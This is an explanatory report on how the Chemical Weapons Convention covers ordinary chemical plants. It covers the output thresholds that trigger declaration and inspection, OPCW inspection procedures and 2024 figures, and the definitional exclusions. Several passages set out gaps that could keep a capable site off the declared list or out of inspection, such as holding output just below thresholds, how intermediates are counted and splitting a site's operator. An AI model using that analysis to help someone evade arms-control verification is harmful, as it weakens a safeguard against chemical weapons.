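# Production Triggers for Other Chemical Production Facilities and the OPCW Formula for Selecting Inspection Sites

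## Why the Convention covers ordinary chemical producers

The Chemical Weapons Convention is an international treaty that bans chemical weapons and opens civilian chemical factories to inspection, so that its members can check that nobody is using them to make such weapons. It entered into force on 29 April 1997. Most of the factories open to inspection make no listed weapons chemicals. They make ordinary organic chemicals, such as solvents, drug ingredients and the building blocks of plastics, and the treaty calls them "other chemical production facilities" (OCPFs). Governments must report these factories once their output passes certain tonnages. A weighted random draw selects the small fraction of them that are inspected each year.

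### The ban and the organisation that checks it

A state that joins the Convention agrees never to develop, produce, acquire, stockpile, transfer or use chemical weapons, and to destroy any that it holds. At the end of 2024 the treaty had 193 members, called States Parties. OPCW's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (2025), a background paper for a United Nations conference, lists four states that were still outside the treaty in September 2025. Israel has signed the treaty but is not a party to it, and Egypt, North Korea and South Sudan have not signed.

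The members run the treaty through the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague, which has three main bodies. The Conference of the States Parties decides the main policy questions and adopts the budget, which sets the number of industry inspections each year. The smaller Executive Council oversees spending and the running of the treaty. According to the encyclopedia article *Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons*, it consists of 41 states that the Conference appoints for two-year terms. The Technical Secretariat is the permanent staff under a Director-General. It receives governments' reports, and its inspectors carry out the inspections.

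For most of its history the OPCW also monitored declared stockpiles. The United States, the last country with a declared stockpile, finished destroying it in July 2023. Some work on weapons continues, notably on the remains of the Syrian programme and on munitions that Japan abandoned in China, but routine inspections now mostly cover industry. The OPCW (2025) reported 229 inspections in 2024, 200 of them at industrial facilities.

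Article VI of the Convention is the basis for those 200. It leaves states free to make and use toxic chemicals for peaceful purposes, and in exchange they must report the relevant activities every year and let inspectors in. The detailed rules are in the treaty's Verification Annex, where Parts VI, VII and VIII each cover one list of chemicals and Part IX covers OCPFs.

### Three lists and a category without one

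The lists are called schedules, and they rank chemicals by how closely they relate to weapons and how much use industry has for them. Schedule 1 covers chemicals, such as the nerve agent VX and the toxin ricin, that states developed or used mainly as weapons and that have little or no peaceful use. Schedule 2 covers chemicals that could serve in weapons production but also have some legitimate uses, and that industry does not make in large commercial quantities. Schedule 3 chemicals could serve in weapons production too, but industry makes them in bulk and has significant uses for them. The rules become less strict from Schedule 1 to Schedule 3. Inspectors may visit any declared Schedule 1 production facility, but they may visit a Schedule 3 site only if it makes more than 200 tonnes a year.

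A system built only on these lists would have a gap, because the ban is wider than the lists. In March 2026, the Director-General restated in OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026) that any toxic chemical becomes a chemical weapon under the treaty when someone uses its toxicity to kill or harm people. The Director-General was responding to the case of epibatidine, a frog toxin that five European governments had concluded was used to poison the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny. Laboratories have been able to synthesise it since the 1990s, when researchers were looking for new painkillers.

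The second reason is that, in some plants, the reactors, distillation columns and ventilation systems used to make a pesticide ingredient can make something else with modest changes. An owner who makes none of the chemicals on the three schedules this year may still have everything needed to make one next year. Part IX therefore covers sites because of what their plants could make. *Your company and the Chemical Weapons Convention*, a UK government guide for firms that face inspection, says these sites come under the treaty because of their "versatile production capabilities".

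Capability is a much looser test than the presence of a named chemical, and the Convention measures it only indirectly. A site falls into the category if it makes enough unscheduled "discrete organic chemicals", which are roughly individual carbon compounds with a name and formula. The thresholds are 200 tonnes a year in general and 30 tonnes a year for certain compounds containing phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine. Tonnage is easy to report and check, but it is a poor guide to versatility because a very large plant may have equipment that can make only one product. The category therefore includes many sites of little interest along with those that matter.

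### Plants, plant sites and declarations

The Convention counts OCPFs by plant site, not by company or production line. A plant is a relatively self-contained area or building that holds one or more production units, along with supporting facilities such as storage and a control laboratory. A plant site consists of one or more plants under a single operational control, with shared offices, utilities, warehouses and waste treatment.

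A declaration is the report on such sites that a government sends to the Technical Secretariat. For OCPFs it is a list, which the government must update within 90 days of the start of each year. Under Part IX, which is included in full in the Federation of American Scientists' online copy of the treaty text, *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, each entry must give the site's name, operator, address, main activities and approximate number of relevant plants. It must also give the site's output within one of three broad bands: under 1,000 tonnes, 1,000 to 10,000 tonnes, or more than 10,000 tonnes. Sites with plants above the 30-tonne threshold give some further detail about those plants. The entry does not have to name the individual chemicals or describe the equipment, which is the reason for inspecting, so the Secretariat knows fairly little about a site before anyone goes there.

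Routine inspections are visits that the Secretariat makes to declared sites as part of its yearly programme, without accusing the state or the company of anything. The treaty also lets one state demand a short-notice challenge inspection of any place in another, declared or not, but no state has ever done so. In practice, the industry regime therefore consists only of routine inspections of sites that governments have reported.

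### What happens during an inspection

The general aim of an OCPF inspection is to confirm that activities at the site match the declaration. The particular aim is to verify that no Schedule 1 chemical is present, and especially that the site is not producing one.

The Secretariat must notify the state at least 120 hours before the inspectors reach the site, the same notice as for Schedule 3 sites, compared with 48 hours for Schedule 2. In Britain, the government office responsible for the treaty telephones the company as soon as it receives the notice. Five days would be long enough to clear away papers or a small batch of product, but it would be much harder to hide installed reactors and pipework, which are a large part of what the inspectors come to see.

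An inspection team usually has two to four members. They land at an airport the state has designated, where officials check their passports, written mandate and equipment, which travels in sealed bags. At the site, the company gives a briefing of up to three hours on its history, layout, products and safety rules. The inspectors need this because, according to the UK government's guide, they arrive with "little, if any, knowledge" of the manufacturing processes. The team may then tour the site, and it agrees a plan for the visit with its hosts.

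The physical inspection concentrates on the plants that make the declared chemicals, especially those that make compounds of phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine. Inspectors commonly ask to see control rooms, laboratories, warehouses and waste treatment as well. According to the UK government, they want to know the number and size of corrosion-resistant reactors, whether a plant can switch between products, how the air is filtered, whether there are vapour detectors or high-security fences, and what medicines the first-aid room stocks. Almost all of these details concern whether people at the site could handle very toxic material and seem prepared for it, rather than how much the plant produces.

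The state may limit what inspectors see through "managed access", a set of techniques for protecting trade secrets. Staff can cover sensitive equipment, log off computers, remove unrelated papers or restrict how many inspectors enter an area. They can also let inspectors choose one building or filing cabinet at random instead of seeing them all. If inspectors want to enter other parts of the site to clear up an ambiguity, they must agree with the state on the extent of access. The company must still show that it is complying, and British officials advise firms to use the techniques sparingly because routine use arouses suspicion.

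Under Part IX, inspectors may also see records where both sides agree that this would help the inspection. Under the British guide, access to relevant records is normal, and firms should have production data, purchase records and safety sheets ready. Even so, the check is lighter than at scheduled sites, where inspectors draw up a mass balance, an account of how much of a chemical came in, was made, was used up and went out. At an OCPF they verify only the total quantity of declared chemicals that the site made in the previous calendar year.

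Sampling is optional. Site staff take the samples while inspectors watch, and the analysis is normally done on site. A sample can go to an outside laboratory only if an ambiguity remains and the state consents. Inspectors rarely use the option. The OPCW recorded sampling and analysis at six of the 200 industry inspections in 2024 and at none in 2021 or 2022, and most sampling takes place at Schedule 2 sites, according to the British guide. Inspectors therefore usually rely on what they see, read and hear to conclude that an OCPF holds no Schedule 1 chemical.

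All of this must be finished within 24 hours unless the state agrees to an extension. The team then has up to another 24 hours to write its preliminary findings. The company and the government can check these for errors and sensitive business information before both sides sign. The final report usually follows within about two weeks.

### How many sites, and how many visits

At the end of 2024, 80 states had declared 4,617 OCPFs. Of these, 4,441 were inspectable, meaning that they had passed the higher output threshold that some sites must reach before inspectors may visit. They made up almost nine-tenths of all inspectable industrial facilities. The table uses OPCW figures, and its last column divides the working days of all inspectors by the number of visits.

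| Category | Declarable | Inspectable | Inspected in 2024 | Share of inspectable | Inspector-days per visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | 28 | 28 | 11 | 39% | 21 |
| Schedule 2 | 457 | 229 | 42 | 18% | 18 |
| Schedule 3 | 400 | 374 | 10 | 3% | 10 |
| OCPF | 4,617 | 4,441 | 137 | 3% | 8 |

In 2024, OCPFs received more than two-thirds of industry inspections and took up about half of the inspectors' time, but only 3 per cent of them were inspected. If every site had the same chance of selection, each could expect an inspection about once in 32 years, but the draw favours some sites and some countries over others. Inspecting every OCPF in one year would take nearly 17 times the inspector-days that the Secretariat spent on all industry inspections in 2024.

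In 2025 the Secretariat again carried out 200 industry inspections, in 39 states, and 130 of them were at OCPFs. The yearly total was 241 before the pandemic, fell to 82 in 2020 and 80 in 2021, and has since recovered most of the way. The plan is for 210 inspections in 2026 and 241 in 2027. The UK welcomed the planned return to the old level in its *Statement to the 30th session of the Conference of States Parties*, but that return may be delayed. The OPCW's Director-General told the Executive Council in March 2026 that worsening security, rising travel costs and restrictions in several countries could prevent the Secretariat from completing that year's plan. Even with 241 inspections a year, the share of OCPFs inspected would stay in the low single digits.

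### What inspectors found in 2024

Inspectors sort the problems they find into three grades. The mildest is a request for further information, which covers slips such as a wrong address or an incorrect number of plants. An "issue requiring further attention" is more serious, such as when the site may have failed to declare a plant or given output figures that were far off. An "uncertainty" means that the team could not reach the conclusion it came for, because records were missing or it did not get enough access to rule out a Schedule 1 chemical.

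The 200 industry inspections in 2024 produced no uncertainties. Eleven led to issues requiring further attention, and in 108 the inspectors recommended that declarations include more information. These figures cover all four categories, so they do not give an error rate for OCPFs. According to the British guide, small discrepancies are particularly common at OCPFs, while more serious issues arise mostly at Schedule 2 and 3 sites.

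The absence of uncertainties is good evidence about the sites that inspectors visited, where they got enough access and documents to do their job. It is weaker evidence about the thousands of OCPFs that were not visited, and no evidence about factories that governments never declared. The 108 requests mean that more than half of the visits turned up something to add or correct in a declaration, and the Secretariat relies on declarations to choose where to go next. In 2024 such errors also sent inspectors to three OCPFs that turned out not to be inspectable.

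## The 200-tonne and 30-tonne triggers

Part IX sets two tonnage limits, or triggers, that count output in different ways. A government must declare any plant site that exceeds either trigger, unless the site makes only explosives or hydrocarbons.

### What each trigger counts

Under paragraph 1(a) of Part IX, in FAS's copy of the text, the 200-tonne trigger covers any plant site that made more than 200 tonnes of unscheduled discrete organic chemicals (DOCs) in the previous calendar year "by synthesis", which roughly means through a chemical reaction. The figure is a total for all such chemicals and all plants on the site, so a site that makes six tonnes each of 40 DOCs, 240 tonnes in all, exceeds the threshold.

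The 30-tonne trigger covers unscheduled DOCs that contain phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine, known as PSF chemicals. If any plant on a site made more than 30 tonnes of one PSF chemical in the previous calendar year, that plant is a "PSF-plant" and the government must declare the site, however little else the site makes. Companies do not add together different PSF chemicals or the output of separate plants for this test, so two plants that each make 20 tonnes of the same sulfur compound both stay under the limit.

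PSF chemicals are a type of DOC, so every tonne of them also counts towards the 200-tonne trigger. Companies and officials often mistakenly treat them as a separate class and leave them out of the site's total, according to the OPCW's *Declarations Handbook 2013*, a guide for governments that the Secretariat revised in 2022.

Adding up that total can be difficult because one chemical is often the raw material for the next. When a single plant carries out several steps, only the final product counts, or the last intermediate that is a DOC if the final product is not one. When one plant passes an intermediate to another plant on the same site, both the intermediate and the product count. If one plant makes 110 tonnes of an intermediate and a second plant on the site turns all of it into 100 tonnes of product, the total is 210 tonnes and the government must declare the site. If one plant did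 both steps, the total would be 100 tonnes and the site would not have to be declared. The distinction between a plant and a production unit can therefore determine whether a site must be declared, and the OPCW lists confusion over the number of plants as one of the most common problems in these declarations.

### Why phosphorus, sulfur and fluorine

The limit is lower for PSF chemicals because many chemical weapons contain phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine. The U.S. government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Convention* describes the emphasis on PSF plants as a way to focus on the types of elements found in weapons agents. The nerve agent sarin contains phosphorus and fluorine, the nerve agent VX contains phosphorus and sulfur, and the blister agent sulfur mustard (mustard gas) contains sulfur. All three are Schedule 1 chemicals. A plant that already makes other compounds of these elements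 is likely to have more of the raw materials, equipment and experience needed to make such agents than a plant that makes simple alcohols.

The three elements are a rough filter. The *Global Chemical Industry Compliance Programme* (2006), a handbook for companies, gives the example of trichlorofluoromethane, a chlorofluorocarbon of the kind once common in refrigerators and spray cans, which counts as a PSF chemical because of a single fluorine atom. Some Schedule 1 agents, though, contain none of the three elements. Nitrogen mustards contain nitrogen and chlorine, and lewisites contain arsenic and chlorine. A plant that works with similar nitrogen or arsenic compounds is subject only to the general 200-tonne trigger.

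### Declarable sites and inspectable sites

Paragraph 9 of Part IX allows routine inspections of any site that exceeded the 200-tonne trigger. A site listed only because of a PSF plant can be inspected when such a plant makes more than 200 tonnes of a single PSF chemical.

The U.S. government points out that the rule about PSF plants is redundant, because a plant that makes more than 200 tonnes of one PSF chemical already puts its site over the 200-tonne trigger. The government says the rule is there to make clear that 30 tonnes of a PSF chemical requires a declaration but not an inspection. In practice, a site is inspectable if it made more than 200 tonnes of unscheduled DOCs of any kind. The U.S. Bureau of Industry and Security, which regulates American companies under the treaty, uses this simpler test in its *Part 715*.

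Official summaries sometimes blur the distinction. The *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2026), by the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero, the British ministry responsible for the treaty, describes sites in its glossary as "subject to verification" above 200 tonnes, or above 30 tonnes for PSF chemicals. A reader could easily conclude that 30 tonnes is enough to make a site subject to inspection.

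At the end of 2024, 176 of the declared OCPFs, or just under 4 per cent, fell between the two limits and so were not inspectable. The U.S. government calls the low declaration limit a confidence-building measure. Any member state can ask the Secretariat for the lists of declared sites, and a government with suspicions could use them to decide where to request a challenge inspection, which has no tonnage limit.

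### What governments report

The form for each site asks for basic details, the main activities and the broad range for total output, and it has a part on PSF plants. The government gives the number of these plants and sorts them into four output ranges, from under 200 tonnes to more than 10,000. It must also state whether the site made more than 200 tonnes of any one PSF chemical.

The description of main activities consists of three-digit product group codes, such as 512 for alcohols and phenols and 591 for pesticides. These groups are wide. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Chemical Weapons Convention guidance notes* (2025) list among the examples under code 591 both parathion, an insecticide from the same broad family of phosphorus compounds as the nerve agents, and trifluralin, a weedkiller that is a PSF chemical only because it contains fluorine. A site with code 591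 and one small PSF plant could be making either.

Governments do not have to name the chemicals, so the Secretariat often cannot tell from a declaration whether the site belongs on the list. According to the OPCW, inspectors discover most mistaken declarations only when they arrive at the site, although some governments volunteer the names.

Governments do not have to report an OCPF's capacity either, meaning how much its plants could make if they ran full time. For Schedule 2 plants, however, governments must declare production capacity for each chemical above the threshold, so the treaty's negotiators did not always regard capacity as too secret or too difficult to report.

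### Five test cases

The table applies the rules to five imaginary sites. Each has one plant and makes nothing else.

| Output in the previous calendar year | Total | Declarable | Inspectable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 199 tonnes of one solvent | 199 tonnes | No | No |
| 150 tonnes of a solvent and 60 tonnes of one PSF chemical | 210 tonnes | Yes, under both triggers | Yes |
| Three PSF chemicals, 29 tonnes of each | 87 tonnes | No | No |
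| 35 tonnes of one PSF chemical | 35 tonnes | Yes, under the 30-tonne trigger | No |
| Nothing, because a large multipurpose plant stood idle | 0 tonnes | No | No |

The solvent producer is just below the trigger. Two more tonnes of the solvent, or of any other unscheduled DOC, would make the site both declarable and inspectable. Producing exactly 200 tonnes would not, because the trigger is "more than 200".

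If the company wrongly left the PSF chemical out of the total for the site with 150 tonnes of solvent and 60 tonnes of a PSF chemical, the total would be 150 tonnes instead of 210. The site would still be on the list because of its PSF plant, but it would appear not to be inspectable.

Under the OPCW's Handbook, a plant that makes three PSF chemicals at 29 tonnes each is not a PSF plant, even though its combined PSF output is 87 tonnes, well above 30. If it also made 114 tonnes of a solvent, the site's total would reach 201 tonnes and the site would become declarable and inspectable, but the declaration would show no PSF plants. A plant could even make 28 tonnes each of seven PSF chemicals, 196 tonnes altogether, without being declarable. A plant that switches among seven such products in a year is probably more versatile than one that makes 35 tonnes of a single PSF chemical, yet only the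 single-product plant is declarable.

Governments can set a stricter domestic test. Britain's Department of Trade and Industry (1996) required companies to notify it if any plant made more than 30 tonnes of "PSF-chemicals", in the plural. Read literally, that wording covers a plant making 29 tonnes each of three such chemicals. Current British guidance follows the treaty and refers to an individual chemical.

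The site producing 35 tonnes of one PSF chemical is typical of sites that must be declared but that the Secretariat cannot choose for routine inspection. Its declaration would show one plant, which is also a PSF plant, in the lowest output range.

The Handbook does not mention idle plants, but the triggers depend only on what a site made, so an idle plant in working order might not appear in any declaration. A plant that closed during the year still counts if it made any unscheduled DOCs before closing, and OPCW applies this even if the owner has since dismantled the plant.

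### How a British company applies the test

In Britain the process begins when the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero sends a company a legal notice under the Chemical Weapons Act 1996. The company must complete an online declaration by the date in the notice. It commits an offence if it fails to do so without a reasonable excuse or if it knowingly gives false information. The form begins with questions to establish whether the site has anything to declare.

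An imaginary site has two plants. One made 220 tonnes of a 65 per cent solution of a solvent. The other made 40 tonnes of a fluorine compound and 25 tonnes of a sulfur compound, both undiluted. The company counts only the DOC in a solution, so the solvent contributes 143 tonnes (65 per cent of 220). The two PSF chemicals add 65 tonnes, bringing the site's total to 208 tonnes. The company must declare the site, and inspectors may visit it.

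The company then enters two plants and the lowest range of total output. It reports one PSF plant, because the fluorine compound alone exceeds 30 tonnes, and answers "no" to the question about more than 200 tonnes of a single PSF chemical. To find the range for the PSF plant, it adds the fluorine and sulfur compounds and gets 65 tonnes. Someone authorized to sign for the company must then approve the declaration.

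If the company had made 200 tonnes of the solution instead of 220, with the same equipment and range of products, the total would have been 195 tonnes. The government would still have declared the site because of the fluorine compound, but inspectors could not have chosen it.

National rules can lead companies to declare identical plants in different production ranges. If a plant makes 190 tonnes of one PSF chemical and 25 tonnes of another, a British company would add the two and report the plant in the range from 200 to 1,000 tonnes. An American company would report 190 tonnes and put the plant in the range below, because BIS's rule leaves out any PSF chemical made in quantities below 30 tonnes. The site would be inspectable in either country, since its total for the 200-tonne trigger is 215 tonnes.

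### Last year's output and present capacity

The triggers are meant to find sites that could make weapons, but they measure what sites have recently made. The difference may not matter much for a busy plant, and matters most when a plant is idle, new or running well below capacity. A site with enough equipment to make thousands of tonnes a year could stay off the list if it made only 199.

A new site that starts production in January need not be on the list until the end of March of the following year, about 15 months later, and the Secretariat cannot choose it for a routine OCPF inspection until then. The rules for scheduled chemicals partly avoid this problem by requiring forecasts, which governments do not have to make for OCPFs. Governments must declare a Schedule 3 plant site in advance if they expect a plant there to exceed 30 tonnes in the coming year, and they must report any later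 additions to the plan at least five days before the activity begins.

In the United States, a company that expects an inspectable site to stay at or below 200 tonnes for the rest of the year can notify BIS by 15 December. BIS then informs the OPCW that the site is not inspectable in the next calendar year. Without that notice, the site would remain open to inspection for at least the first 90 days of that year, while the government prepared its new declaration. The company must submit a correction if the site's output exceeds 200 tonnes. This arrangement avoids unnecessary inspections, but American companies do not have to report in advance that a new site will exceed the limit.

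Sites can also stay on the list too long. Some governments used to leave a site out of their yearly update, believing this removed it from the list, but the Secretariat assumed the site was still producing as before. This led to a significant number of unnecessary inspections. In 2008 the Secretariat recommended that governments replace their entire list every year, and on average 99 per cent of OCPF entries are now new each year, according to OPCW.

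A trigger based on capacity would cover idle plants and plants that hold their output to 199 tonnes, but capacity is much harder to establish than past output. A multipurpose reactor may make far more of one product than of another, depending on reaction time, cleaning between batches and the number of shifts, so engineers could reasonably disagree about its capacity. Companies already keep evidence of past output, and the *Global Chemical Industry Compliance Programme* suggests that they take the figure from batch records, flow meters, stock logs and shipping documents, several of which inspectors can compare. Capacity in tonnes would also be as poor a guide to a plant's versatility as output is.

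Because the triggers are based on output, the lists of declared sites also change as the industry moves from country to country, without any amendment to the treaty. The number of British organisations that declared DOC production fell from 153 in 1998 to 66 in 2025, according to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero. In India, the number of declared OCPFs rose from 360 in 2007 to 602 in 2023, according to the country's National Authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention.

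A possible compromise is to apply the Schedule 2 time period to OCPFs. A Schedule 2 site remains declarable if it exceeded the threshold in any of the previous three calendar years or expects to exceed it in the next. The same rule would keep a large OCPF on the list through a year or two of idleness, and companies could supply the figures from records they already use. It would not affect plants that stayed below 200 tonnes throughout.

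### The case for other tonnages

The present limits came out of a dispute over whether to include these facilities. According to the U.S. government, some negotiating countries wanted routine inspections at every facility capable of making chemicals for weapons, to deter secret production. Others wanted to leave such facilities out because they feared harm to their chemical industries and thought the facilities would be difficult to identify. The compromise required governments to declare the most significant facilities from the start but delayed routine inspections until the fourth year after the treaty entered into force.

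The 200-tonne and 30-tonne thresholds also appear in the rules for Schedule 3 chemicals. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Annual past electronic declaration for Schedule 3 Chemicals* (2025) explains to British companies that declarations become mandatory above 30 tonnes and that the OPCW gains a further power at 200 tonnes. The negotiators therefore set the same declaration limit for an unlisted PSF chemical as for a listed Schedule 3 chemical. Nothing in the American account suggests that they calculated either number from the quantity needed for a weapons programme or from the size of versatile plants.

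There is a good argument for letting inspectors visit PSF plants that make between 30 and 200 tonnes. These plants work with the elements the treaty singles out, and a small plant is not necessarily less capable. If all 176 sites that were declarable but not inspectable in 2024 had been open to inspection, the pool of inspectable sites would have grown by only 4 per cent. With the same 137 visits, the average chance of an inspection would have fallen from about 3.1 to 3.0 per cent.

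Stricter rules would not increase the total number of inspections, which the OPCW's budget fixes, and governments already declare these sites. The usual objection that such rules burden industry therefore has limited force here. However, some inspections would go to smaller companies, for which preparing for inspectors and hosting them for a day may be a greater strain than for a large chemical group.

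The burden argument is stronger against a lower general limit, such as 100 tonnes. Governments would have to find many more small producers, and the published totals do not show how many there are. Some countries doubted that they could list every producer above 200 tonnes and worried that an omission would put them in breach of the treaty, so the negotiators gave governments the right to ask the Secretariat for help. A longer list would also spread a fixed number of inspections over more sites, many of them with no special relevance to weapons.

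Raising the general limit to 1,000 tonnes would shorten the list and reduce companies' paperwork. It would also remove sites that make a few hundred tonnes a year of many different products in adaptable equipment, but keep the largest single-product plants.

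## What the definitions and exclusions leave out

Whether a site must be declared as an OCPF depends not only on tonnage but also on the treaty's definition of a discrete organic chemical (DOC) and an exclusion for certain sites. As a result, a petrochemical complex can make a million tonnes of ethylene a year without appearing in any OCPF declaration, while a small site that makes 201 tonnes of acetone must appear. In other cases, the outcome depends on how a government interprets the words "produced by synthesis".

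### What counts as a discrete organic chemical

To meet the definition, a chemical must belong to the class of "all compounds of carbon except for its oxides, sulfides and metal carbonates". It must also be identifiable by its chemical name, by its structural formula if known, and by its Chemical Abstracts Service registry number if it has one. A division of the American Chemical Society assigns these numbers to individual substances. The definition does not depend on a chemical's toxicity or its resemblance to weapons agents.

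In May 1997, a few weeks after the treaty entered into force, the Conference of the States Parties settled some borderline cases. According to the OPCW's Handbook, the excluded oxides are carbon monoxide and carbon dioxide, the excluded sulfide is carbon disulfide, and carbonyl sulfide falls under both exceptions. The Conference also excluded compounds that contain only carbon and a metal. The *Global Chemical Industry Compliance Programme* interprets the oxide exception more broadly, as covering any compound of only carbon and oxygen, but the difference affects only rare compounds such as carbon suboxide.

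The examples in the table come from the Handbook and from the guidance that the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero gives British companies.

| Substance | DOC? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Carbon disulfide | No | Sulfide of carbon |
| Sodium carbonate | No | Metal carbonate |
| Calcium carbide | No | Only carbon and a metal |
| Sulfuric acid | No | No carbon |
| Sodium cyanide | Yes | Carbon compound outside the exceptions |
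| Toluene | Yes | Hydrocarbon, but the site may be exempt |
| Tetrafluoroethylene | Yes | Also a PSF chemical, because it contains fluorine |
| Polytetrafluoroethylene | No | Polymer |

Carbon disulfide contains sulfur, but it cannot be a PSF chemical because it is not a DOC. A site that makes only carbon disulfide stays off the list, even if it makes 50,000 tonnes. Chemists generally regard cyanide salts as inorganic, but the definition does not exclude them, so they count as DOCs. Sodium thiocyanate is on the British list for the same reason. It also contains sulfur, which makes it a PSF chemical under the treaty, although the British list labels it only as a DOC.

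Chemicals on the three schedules do not count towards the OCPF triggers, because they have their own rules. A site could therefore make 190 tonnes of a solvent and 25 tonnes of triethanolamine, a Schedule 3 chemical, without having to be declared. Although its total is 215 tonnes, it stays below both the 200-tonne threshold for unscheduled DOCs and the 30-tonne threshold for Schedule 3 chemicals.

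Some governments have mistakenly declared sites that make only inorganic chemicals, such as sulfuric acid, or have included polymers in a site's production total. According to the OPCW, errors of interpretation have caused a large proportion of all unnecessary OCPF inspections.

### Polymers

Polymers are long chains of repeating units, and oligomers are short ones. The 1997 decision excluded both from the OCPF rules, even when they contain phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine. According to the British guidance, this is because they do not meet the "discrete" part of the definition.

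Monomers, the small molecules that link to form a polymer chain, are usually DOCs. A company that buys vinyl chloride and turns it into 50,000 tonnes of PVC has nothing to declare, but one that makes more than 200 tonnes of its own vinyl chloride must declare the site. If a plant makes tetrafluoroethylene and converts all of it into the non-stick plastic polytetrafluoroethylene, the tetrafluoroethylene counts because it is the last DOC intermediate.

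States have not agreed on how many repeating units make a molecule an oligomer. The Handbook, which is not binding, recommends treating molecules with three or more repeating units as oligomers, except for three-unit molecules that cannot grow any further, which it treats as DOCs.

The polymer exclusion probably removes few sites that matter. In CBWCB (2009), a bulletin on chemical and biological weapons, Robert Mathews, scientific adviser to the Australian delegation during the negotiations, published a table of reactions used in both commercial and weapons production. The table includes polymers as products of chlorination and fluorination. But the chlorine in PVC and the fluorine in polytetrafluoroethylene are already in the monomer, so a site that carries out the chlorination or fluorination itself can still be on the list of sites.

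### Mixtures and intermediates

Governments do not have to declare Schedule 3 chemicals in mixtures that contain 30 per cent or less of them, but no such exemption exists for DOCs. A company that makes 5,000 tonnes of a 5 per cent solution of an unscheduled DOC has made 250 tonnes of the DOC, so the site belongs on the list. A company that makes the same quantity of a mixture with 25 per cent of a Schedule 3 chemical has made 1,250 tonnes of that chemical, but the mixture does not require a Schedule 3 declaration.

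Blending does not count as production because it involves no chemical reaction. Some pesticide and drug companies buy the active ingredients and only formulate them for sale, and governments have declared such sites by mistake. The British guidance also excludes DOCs that arise as waste, unless the company isolates them for sale or another use.

Intermediates are harder. When one plant carries out several steps, only the final DOC normally counts, but a company may take an intermediate out of the process before using it. The British guidance covers several such cases:

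- If the company stores the intermediate on the site and later returns it to the same plant, only the final product counts.
- If it stores the intermediate off the site, the intermediate counts as well, because inspectors cannot check it there.
- If it draws off part of the intermediate for sale, only the amount sold counts.
- If it keeps the intermediate past the end of the year and then sells it, the intermediate does not count, because the company made it in an earlier year.

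The last rule leaves a gap. A company could make 250 tonnes of an intermediate in December, intending to process it further, but sell it in January instead. Under the guidance, those 250 tonnes would appear in neither year's total.

A more important gap affects the 30-tonne trigger for PSF chemicals. Britain does not count an intermediate as production if the same plant converts all of it into another DOC. A plant could therefore make 500 tonnes of a sulfur compound, turn all of it into a product without sulfur and not count as a PSF plant. The site would still be on the list if its final products exceeded 200 tonnes, but its declaration would not show that the plant makes a sulfur compound. The rule for Schedule 3 chemicals is stricter. Since 2004, a Schedule 3 intermediate has counted if it is stable enough to isolate, even when the plant uses it up without isolating it.

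### Sites that make only hydrocarbons or explosives

Paragraph 2 of Part IX, in the copy on the U.S. government's treaty website, excludes plant sites that "exclusively produced explosives or hydrocarbons". A hydrocarbon is any compound made only of carbon and hydrogen, whatever its size. For explosives, the *Global Chemical Industry Compliance Programme* refers to Class 1 of the United Nations dangerous goods classification, so a chemical does not qualify just because it can explode. Benzoyl peroxide can explode when dry, but it belongs to the United Nations class for organic peroxides, and the British list includes it as an ordinary DOC.

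The word "exclusively" applies to the whole site. A complex that makes only ethylene is exempt, but it loses the exemption if it also makes any ethanol from some of that ethylene. Hydrocarbons and explosives are still DOCs, and the Handbook instructs governments to count them once a site makes any other DOC by synthesis. A complex that makes 500,000 tonnes of ethylene and one tonne of ethanol has a total of 500,001 tonnes, so it must be declared and inspectors may visit it.

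The same rule puts a smaller site on the list if it makes 150 tonnes of toluene and 60 tonnes of acetone, because the total of 210 tonnes exceeds 200 tonnes even though neither product does alone. The government must also count the toluene plant when it reports the number of plants. Some governments and companies have assumed that hydrocarbons and explosives are not DOCs, which led them to report too few plants or the wrong output range.

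Making products that are not DOCs does not seem to affect the exemption. Under the Handbook, a site loses the exemption only by making another DOC, so an ethylene producer that also makes sulfuric acid or a polymer would remain exempt, even though "exclusively", read literally, would disqualify it.

Ownership can also determine whether a site must be declared, because a plant site is under a single operational control. Suppose a complex makes 500,000 tonnes of ethylene in one plant and 100 tonnes of ethanol in another, then hands the ethanol plant to a separate operator with its own offices and utilities. If the two now count as separate plant sites, neither has to be declared, because one makes only hydrocarbons and the other is below 200 tonnes, even though the reactors haven't changed.

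### Whether the reasons for the exclusion hold

Mathews gives the same two reasons for excluding hydrocarbon sites and explosives sites. Some negotiators wanted to exempt facilities they considered less relevant to chemical weapons, and they also wanted to keep the number of OCPFs manageable.

Both reasons are fairly convincing for hydrocarbons. Refineries and ethylene crackers are usually very large, run continuously and have equipment built for a narrow range of products, which makes them poor candidates for conversion. There are also hundreds of refineries worldwide. Industry surveys had already led negotiators to expect several thousand OCPFs, and some feared that the inspection system would overwhelm the Secretariat, companies and governments.

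Low relevance to chemical weapons is an imperfect argument for exempting hydrocarbon plants. Mathews's table lists petrochemicals among the commercial products of alkylation, which is also a step in making some nerve agents. But refinery alkylation typically joins one hydrocarbon to another in a dedicated unit, and the shared name does not make that unit suitable for weapons production. The exemption also does little for large integrated complexes, because making a small amount of another DOC brings all their hydrocarbon output back into the total.

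The case for excluding explosives is weaker. In its favour, the main reaction used to make explosives such as TNT is nitration, which is not one of the five reactions in Mathews's table (chlorination, fluorination, esterification, phosphorylation and alkylation). An explosives maker with only nitration equipment may have little experience of the chemistry behind nerve and blister agents.

However, the treaty covers OCPFs because of what they could make, so equipment matters as well as experience. Mathews describes typical multipurpose plants as having corrosion-resistant reactors, pipes, pumps and valves, as well as effluent controls and safety features. Explosives makers are likely to have some of the same features, because nitration uses strong acids and carries a risk of explosion. Many also have secure sites, and some have experience of filling munitions, which is rare among solvent producers.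 Conversion could still require new equipment, because a reactor that withstands nitric acid may not withstand chlorine or fluorine compounds.

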